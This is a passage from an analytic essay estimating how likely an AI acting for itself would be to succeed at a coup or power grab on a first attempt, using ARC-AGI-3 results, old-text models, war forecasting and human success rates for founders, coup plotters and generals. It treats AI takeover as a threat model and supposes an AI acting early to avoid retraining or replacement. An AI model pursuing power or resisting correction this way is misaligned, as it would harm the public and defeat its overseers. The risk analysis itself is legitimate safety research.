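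By November, the best models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%. The ability is recent, and many smaller or freely downloadable models were still below 6%.

### How much experience Astra needed

With the memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a shorthand for each game to keep track of what it had learned. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" recorded a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another, Astra noted the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

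In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. No guide to the game existed for it to copy.

AlphaStar needed thousands of years of play, but Astra learned each game within a single task, usually from fewer moves than a person needed. This is strong evidence that models don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new. An AI that gets only one attempt at something would have to learn during that attempt, as Astra did.

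But the count of moves leaves out any practice the model had before the test. The foundation suspects that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the right number for each colour in those puzzles without being told the code. Developers could do the same with turn-based games, which are easy to generate and score. If they did, Astra would be more like a pilot with years in simulators than someone who can cope with anything. However, the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on similar games is unlikely to explain the whole result. The human testers had also practised for years with real objects.

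The score counts only moves, so a model can think between them for any length of time without penalty. Astra's best run cost more than $300 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Those payments gave testers a reason to finish games but not to save moves, so they might have needed fewer moves if they had tried. However, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat.

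### What the games leave out

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra can learn everything a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's ability to build a working model of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks.

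Several other differences matter more for someone attempting a coup or a campaign. The guards in the maze follow set rules and don't adapt to the player. Nothing in the game changes between moves, so Astra could think for an hour before its next one, whereas a garrison that hears shooting will react in the meantime. Each game also opens with an easy level that teaches the player how it works.

Above all, mistakes in the games are easy to reverse. The testers could restart a level, and some games let the player undo a move, so a good way to learn what a key does is to press it. A plotter can't find out whether a colonel is loyal by asking him to join and then taking it back. Astra's result is therefore most informative about the parts of an undertaking where the actor can probe safely, such as learning to use an unfamiliar radio system or finding a way around a building. Running a business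 falls in between, because it can survive many mistakes but customers and suppliers react to what it does. Models were still losing money with real customers in December 2026.

### New results in mathematics

The proofs of the famous open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 were also missing from the written record. But mathematics shares the features that make the games learnable. Its rules never change, no opponent is trying to prevent the proof, and a failed attempt uses up only time and electricity. In January, Zahavy (2026) argued in *LLMs can't jump* that AI was rapidly mastering deduction but had no way to come up with new explanations, as Einstein did with general relativity when there was little data. Astra's success counts against the broadest version of this claim, because each game required it to guess at hidden rules. However, Astra could gather plenty of data to test its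 guesses, while a plotter who has to explain why a colonel has suddenly gone quiet has very little.

### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A few researchers have trained models only on old texts. These texts describe nothing that happened after the cut-off date, so testing the models on later events is the most direct test of how a model handles situations its training data doesn't cover.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model, talkie, on English texts from before 1931 and measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability for its length, and is measured in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter). Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

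*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in surprise for TypewriterLM, whose training texts end in 1913, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. This shows that the later events were new to the older models, but not how well those models would have dealt with them. The next thirty years would also have astonished a well-informed person in 1913, who might still have made good decisions during them.

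Levine and colleagues came closer to testing performance by asking such models to write programs in Python, a language that appeared some sixty years after their texts end. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 tries at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which includes a lot of code. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and produced the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. It had apparently learned from old books, or from the examples, that one operation can undo another, but it could do very little with the idea.

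The result supports the first-timer view, though these models are weak by current standards. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens, while leading models learn from trillions, because little old text is available in digital form. Luo and colleagues asked the models about events from before their own cut-offs, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some real information. The best version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2% of events, and Talkie for 34.5%. Models that recall so little of their own period are weak evidence of what a model could do if it had learned its texts thoroughly. Levine and colleagues also found that their models got slowly but steadily better at programming as size increased.

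*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models with a similar cut-off, cites earlier research in which models did worse on text from after their training period, and making them larger did not by itself solve the problem. Unfamiliar wording can also lower a model's score, even when the situation is familiar. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as someone cooking or fishing, and had Claude rewrite the scenes in the prose of about 1800 without changing the activities. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%.

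Text from after the cut-off dates also leaks into the training data. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a library had dated a long-running series by its first volume. Such leaks make a model look better at anticipating the future than it is. They were rare in TypewriterLM, which gave informative answers about fewer than 1% of later events.

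### A war after the cut-off

Leading models also have cut-off dates, though more recent ones, so researchers can test much stronger models on later events. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the war in the Middle East that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave several models the news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. They needed a new war because models that already know how a war ended can't reliably ignore the outcome, even when told to.

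On 27 February, the day before the strikes, all the models recognised that war was close. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, and thought the United States might be using its forces mainly to get a deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 thought the build-up was already so large that Washington could hardly back down. Claude was right, though one correct judgement could easily be luck.

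The next day's questions tested how the models used a precedent. The news reports mentioned a twelve-day war in June 2025, in which Iran had responded with restraint. Claude and Gemini argued that Iran's leaders would be less cautious this time because they had already survived one attack. Here the models behaved more like a widely read veteran than like the planners of the Maginot Line, who assumed that the enemy would behave as it had last time.

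Li and colleagues found the models most reliable about economics and supplies, and less consistent on political questions where several governments were sending ambiguous signals. The models also expected the fighting to be contained quickly, and shifted towards predicting a longer conflict only as more news came in. Coups depend heavily on ambiguous signals, and plotters may not have a week to correct their first impression.

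No experienced diplomats answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether they would have done better. Li and colleagues judged the models' reasoning mainly by reading it, when they already knew how the first weeks of the war had gone. The war was new, but the models had read about hundreds of earlier wars between states. An AI making its own bid for power would have no such precedents, and it would have to act on its forecasts instead of just writing them down.

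## Whose success rates the human figures record

No AI has staged a coup or run a military campaign, so anyone estimating an AI's chances may start from how often people succeed. About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, for example. If novices made most of those attempts, people can succeed about that often without experience, and a model that has only read about coups might do about as well. But if veterans made most of them, the figure could be much too high for a model.

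A success rate is an average over a reference class, the set of past attempts from which somebody calculated it. Suppose veterans made a share *w* of the attempts and succeeded at rate *v*, while novices made the rest and succeeded at rate *n*. The pooled rate is

*p* = *w*·*v* + (1 − *w*)·*n*

which can also be written *p* − *n* = *w*(*v* − *n*). The pooled rate therefore exceeds the novices' rate by the gap between the two groups multiplied by the veterans' share. If there are few veterans, the pooled rate is close to the novices' rate, however good the veterans are. But if nobody knows the share, the pooled rate reveals very little. A rate of 50% could mean that veterans and novices both succeed half the time. It could also come from equal numbers of veterans who succeed 80% of the time and novices who succeed 20% of the time.

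### Founders with and without a record

The formula is easiest to apply to company founders, because researchers have counted the two groups separately. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) followed 8,753 founders whose companies had raised venture capital. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After adjusting for factors such as industry, year and location, they found that founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 22% for founders who had failed before and 21% for first-timers.

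An earlier summary, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2008), put first-timers' success rate at 18%, but Gompers and colleagues had raised this to 21% by their January 2009 draft. If one founder in ten is a veteran, the older figure gives a pooled rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 18% = 19.2%, and the published one gives 21.9%. Either way, the pooled rate is close to the first-timers' own.

Founders on their second or later company made 10.6% of the attempts. Before any adjustment, they succeeded 29.1% of the time and first-timers 25.3%, for a pooled rate of 25.7%. But only 36.7% of these repeat founders had succeeded the first time. Founders with a past success therefore made only about 4% of all attempts, and almost all the attempts behind the overall rate were by people who had never succeeded at this before.

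This might seem to make the rate a fair guide for a model, which has never succeeded either. The study also gives some reason to think earlier attempts help little. Founders who had failed before did only about one percentage point better than first-timers, a difference that could easily be chance. Repeat founders had also done unusually well with their first companies, before they had any experience. Perhaps they were better founders from the start, although a first success probably also made it easier to raise money again.

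However, most of these first-timers were not beginners at business. Gompers and colleagues could identify earlier companies only if those had raised venture capital, so someone who had already run three restaurants would count as a first-timer. They also cite research which found that many founders of fast-growing companies got the idea while working for someone else, and that in medical devices, people who had worked for prominent companies did better. A first-time founder may have spent fifteen years selling to the customers the new company needs. (The shopkeepers in the business-training trials weren't novices either.)

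First-timers could also draw on their investors' experience. Those with more experienced investors succeeded 20.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for those with less experienced ones. Among founders who had already succeeded, the investors' experience made almost no difference. Part of the gap may arise because experienced investors are better at picking good founders, but they also give advice and make introductions. The first-timers' success rate therefore partly reflects help from veterans.

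Skill is only part of the successful founders' advantage. Some of it also seems to come from choosing the right moment. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985, and founders who had picked a good industry and year once tended to do so again. Gompers and colleagues think that such a record attracts engineers, suppliers and customers, who make the next company more likely to succeed. A model might learn something about timing by reading business history, but reading wouldn't give it a founder's reputation.

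### Half of all coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) is the source of the standard figure for coups. Powell and Thyne checked events from 14 earlier lists against news reports and other sources, and found 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. They defined an attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the head of government, and counted it as a success if the plotters held power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991, who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, therefore failed. Powell and Thyne still update the list. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and allowed up to a week before recording how it ended.

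A figure so close to half suggests that a coup is like tossing a coin, but very few plotters face even odds. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, divided 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 according to who led them. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas, succeeded 76.4% of the time. All other officers, whom the paper calls combat officers, succeeded 29% of the time. Combat officers made about 60% of the attempts, so the pooled rate is

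0.4 × 76.4% + 0.6 × 29% ≈ 48%.

The formula is the same as before, but the groups are insiders and outsiders instead of veterans and novices. Albrecht and colleagues recorded the plotters' positions, not whether they had plotted before. Most probably had not, because a plotter who fails often ends up in prison, in exile or dead, and one who succeeds has less reason to plot again.

There are exceptions. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer in Ghana, led a failed uprising in May 1979, came to power three weeks later when other soldiers freed him, and seized power again at the end of 1981. Gamal Abdel Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952 as an outsider. In 1954, as a member of the junta, he pushed aside General Naguib, who had taken part in the first coup. People often join a junta through a coup, so the insiders probably include more veterans than the outsiders do. Experience may therefore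 explain some of the insiders' higher success rate, but their positions also gave them other advantages.

### What a first-time plotter has already practised

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, offers an explanation of why position matters so much. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) combines data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 with long interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. Officers fear a civil war and don't want to be on the losing side, so they tend to support whoever they think the other officers will support, even if they would prefer the other side to win. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

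Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, describes one of Singh's examples in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone there supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. If nobody does, each commander has reason to think the others have agreed.

A general may never have done this before, but he has chaired meetings of commanders for years. He knows which of them speak first and which wait to see what the others do. He has also given unwelcome orders and watched how people took them. Throughout his career, he has been doing much of what he needs to do on the night.

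Junior officers have practised different things. In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders and occupied a large part of the area. But *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes them as timid and almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. Their daily work had taught them to lead small units and obey generals, but the coup required them to confront generals. Orbach thinks the decisive event was Emperor Hirohito's order to suppress the coup, so it might have failed even if they had had more practice.

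A plotter may also have lived through earlier coups led by others. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh explains that coups are more common in countries that have had them before, partly because officers judge a new attempt's chances by how the last one went. A colonel in such a country may have seen two or three coups as a younger officer and had to choose a side each time. Singh also found plotters who had begun planning years in advance. Such people are first-timers only in the sense that they have never led a coup.

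Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, questions his explanation of why rank helps, pointing out that senior officers may control more force. But majors and colonels directly command most of the fighting units, and they succeed less often than generals. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country, but the relationship between rank and success also appears in the worldwide data.

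Rank brings authority as well as practice, and the data can't separate their effects. Soldiers obey a general partly because he is good at giving orders and partly because of his rank. Even if a model learned everything the general knows about handling officers, it would still lack that rank. So the insiders' 76% success rate would probably be too high for a model acting for itself, even if it were as skilled as they are.

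### Eisenhower in North Africa

Generals are often in a similar position at the start of a war. On 8 November 1942, American and British troops under Dwight Eisenhower landed in Morocco and Algeria, which the French government at Vichy controlled. Eisenhower had been an officer for 27 years but had never led troops in battle. He had spent the First World War training tank crews in Pennsylvania. Later he came first in his class at the army's staff college, worked for years with politicians in Washington and Manila, and helped run an exercise in Louisiana involving about 400,000 soldiers.

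His results roughly matched this preparation. The landings, which took enormous organisation, succeeded, and within days he had approved a deal with a French admiral that stopped most of the fighting with the French. He did worse commanding against the Germans. The Allied advance on Tunis stalled in December. In February 1943 the Germans broke through at the Kasserine Pass, and the Americans lost about 6,000 men killed, wounded or captured. Eisenhower then replaced the American corps commander, Lloyd Fredendall, with George Patton. In May the German and Italian forces in Tunisia surrendered.

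A table of campaigns would list Eisenhower's as a success for a first-time commander, but he was new mainly to battle, and he had six months to recover from his mistakes. He also had help from British subordinates, such as Harold Alexander and Andrew Cunningham, who had been fighting the Germans and Italians for years. Similarly, Pizarro had never captured an Inca ruler before Cajamarca, but he had already fought in the Americas.

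### New to the whole, practised in the parts

Most of the founders, plotters and generals in these figures had never attempted the whole undertaking before, but they had experience with its parts. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a coup requires five skills: planning movements, giving orders, keeping units in contact, judging other officers, and convincing a country that it has a new government. Suppose also that each skill succeeds or fails independently, and that the coup succeeds only if all five do.

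Suppose a task requires five skills. An officer has practised the first four for twenty years and manages each with probability 0.9. The fifth is new to him, and he manages it with probability 0.6, so his chance of completing the task is 0.9⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.39. A model knows all five only from reading and manages each with probability 0.7, so its chance is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The model is better than the officer at the skill that is new to him, but its lower success rate on the other four outweighs that advantage. Treating the officer's 39% as the success rate of first-timers and applying it to the model would overestimate the model's chance by more than a factor of two.

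Other numbers give the opposite result.

| Invented case | Each of the four familiar skills | The new skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer new to coups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Model that has only read | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Model that is better throughout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Model that is slightly weaker at the new skill | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Model with one serious weakness | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

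A model that is equally good at all five skills becomes more likely to succeed than the officer once its probability of managing each one passes about 0.83, even if it is still worse than he is at everything he has practised. Conversely, the last row shows that a model could easily beat the officer at four skills, and so look like a veteran in most tests, but still be less likely to succeed because of the fifth.

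The result depends on the assumption of independence as much as on the numbers. If one hidden fact, such as how unpopular the government is, determines how hard every part will be, then success in one part makes success in the others more likely. In the extreme case, whoever manages the hardest part also manages the rest, so the chance of overall success equals the lowest of the five probabilities. That chance is 0.6 for the officer and 0.7 for the model, so the model is now more likely to succeed, even though both have the same skills as in the first calculation. Real undertakings presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme.

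The officer's advantage also depends on whether failed attempts can be repeated. If both could retry each failed skill once, with the same chance as before, the officer would succeed about 81% of the time and the model about 62%, making the officer's chance about 1.3 times the model's instead of 2.3 times. Practice in the individual skills should therefore matter less in a business, which can survive a bad month, than in a coup, where one failure may end the attempt.

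### Attempts that somebody thought worth making

People also choose when to try. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate then measures how good the odds must be before plotters will take that risk, and shows little about the governments they attack.

A simplified model shows how this could work. Let *G* be what a plotter expects to gain from success, *L* what he expects to lose from failure, and *p* his chance of succeeding. The attempt is worth making if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss matter equally to him, *p* must be greater than one half. If plotters usually act as soon as their chances pass that point, about half of them will succeed, whether they are brilliant or mediocre. Brilliant plotters will reach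 that point sooner and more often, so their skill will increase the number of coups they can attempt but hardly change their success rate.

This may explain why the overall rate is near one half, but the difference between insiders and outsiders is harder to explain this way. If combat officers act when their chance is only 29%, they must value success about 2.4 times as much as they fear failure. Insiders who wait for a 76% chance must fear failure about 3.2 times as much as they value success. That is possible, since a chief of staff has a comfortable position to lose and a captain may not. But outsiders may also overestimate their chances, in which case their low success rate reflects bad judgement as well as boldness.

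Calculations of coup success rates rarely include abandoned plots. In the early 1930s, a group of mid-ranking Japanese officers called the Cherry Blossom Society twice planned a coup and backed off when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed about to resist. Powell and Thyne leave such plots out because journalists often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify arrests. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a database at the University of Illinois, does include known conspiracies. It lists 472 coups that succeeded between 1945 and early 2026, 408 attempts that failed and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. It would presumably be lower still if it included undiscovered plots.

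The same kind of selection affects the other figures. The founders had all persuaded investors to back them, so their 21% success rate doesn't apply to someone who only has an idea for a company. Eisenhower landed in North Africa partly because the British thought an invasion of France in 1942 would fail. If the Allies had invaded France that year, Eisenhower might have lost, even with the same training.

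An AI would also choose when to act, if it could. One that judged its chances well and was free to wait might succeed at least as often as human plotters, even if it were bad at several of the skills involved. But an AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it soon might have to act when a careful colonel would wait. Human success rates would then overstate its chances, because they come mostly from people who could wait for better odds.

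### Applying a human rate to a model

A human success rate gives some information about a model's chances. It shows that people with a certain preparation can do something, and roughly how hard they find it. If experienced officers with troops under their command fail at a task 70% of the time, anyone who expects a model to do it easily needs to explain what advantage the model has over them, and the rate can't show whether it has one.

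The most useful comparison depends on the model's role. If it advised a general, the general would supply the rank, the acquaintances and the years of command. The insiders' rate would then be a reasonable starting point for judging how much the advice added. First-time founders with experienced investors are a rough parallel. Their advantage of 6.6 percentage points is probably larger than the effect of the investors' help, because those investors may also have chosen better founders. It is unclear whether a model that has only read about business could help as much as people who have spent years in it.

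A model acting for itself is unlike any of these groups. Combat officers are the closest in one respect, since they are also outsiders, but they have soldiers who are used to obeying them. A model might do much worse than their 29% success rate, but it could also do better. Davidson points out that a leader with robot soldiers programmed to follow orders would have much less need to win over human ones. With such an army, a coup might no longer depend on what each officer expects the others to do. Past success rates for any of these groups would then describe a different kind of undertaking.

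Testing the parts separately would be more informative, because researchers can give people and models the same tasks in planning, persuasion or bargaining. The human success rate would then help them estimate the part that nobody can test. In the invented example, officers succeed 39% of the time overall and manage each of the four familiar skills 90% of the time. Dividing 0.39 by 0.9⁴ gives about 0.6, which is how often they manage the new skill. This calculation works for the officers because their overall success rate is known from a count of their coups. For a model, researchers could measure the four familiar skills but would still have to guess its success rate on the fifth.
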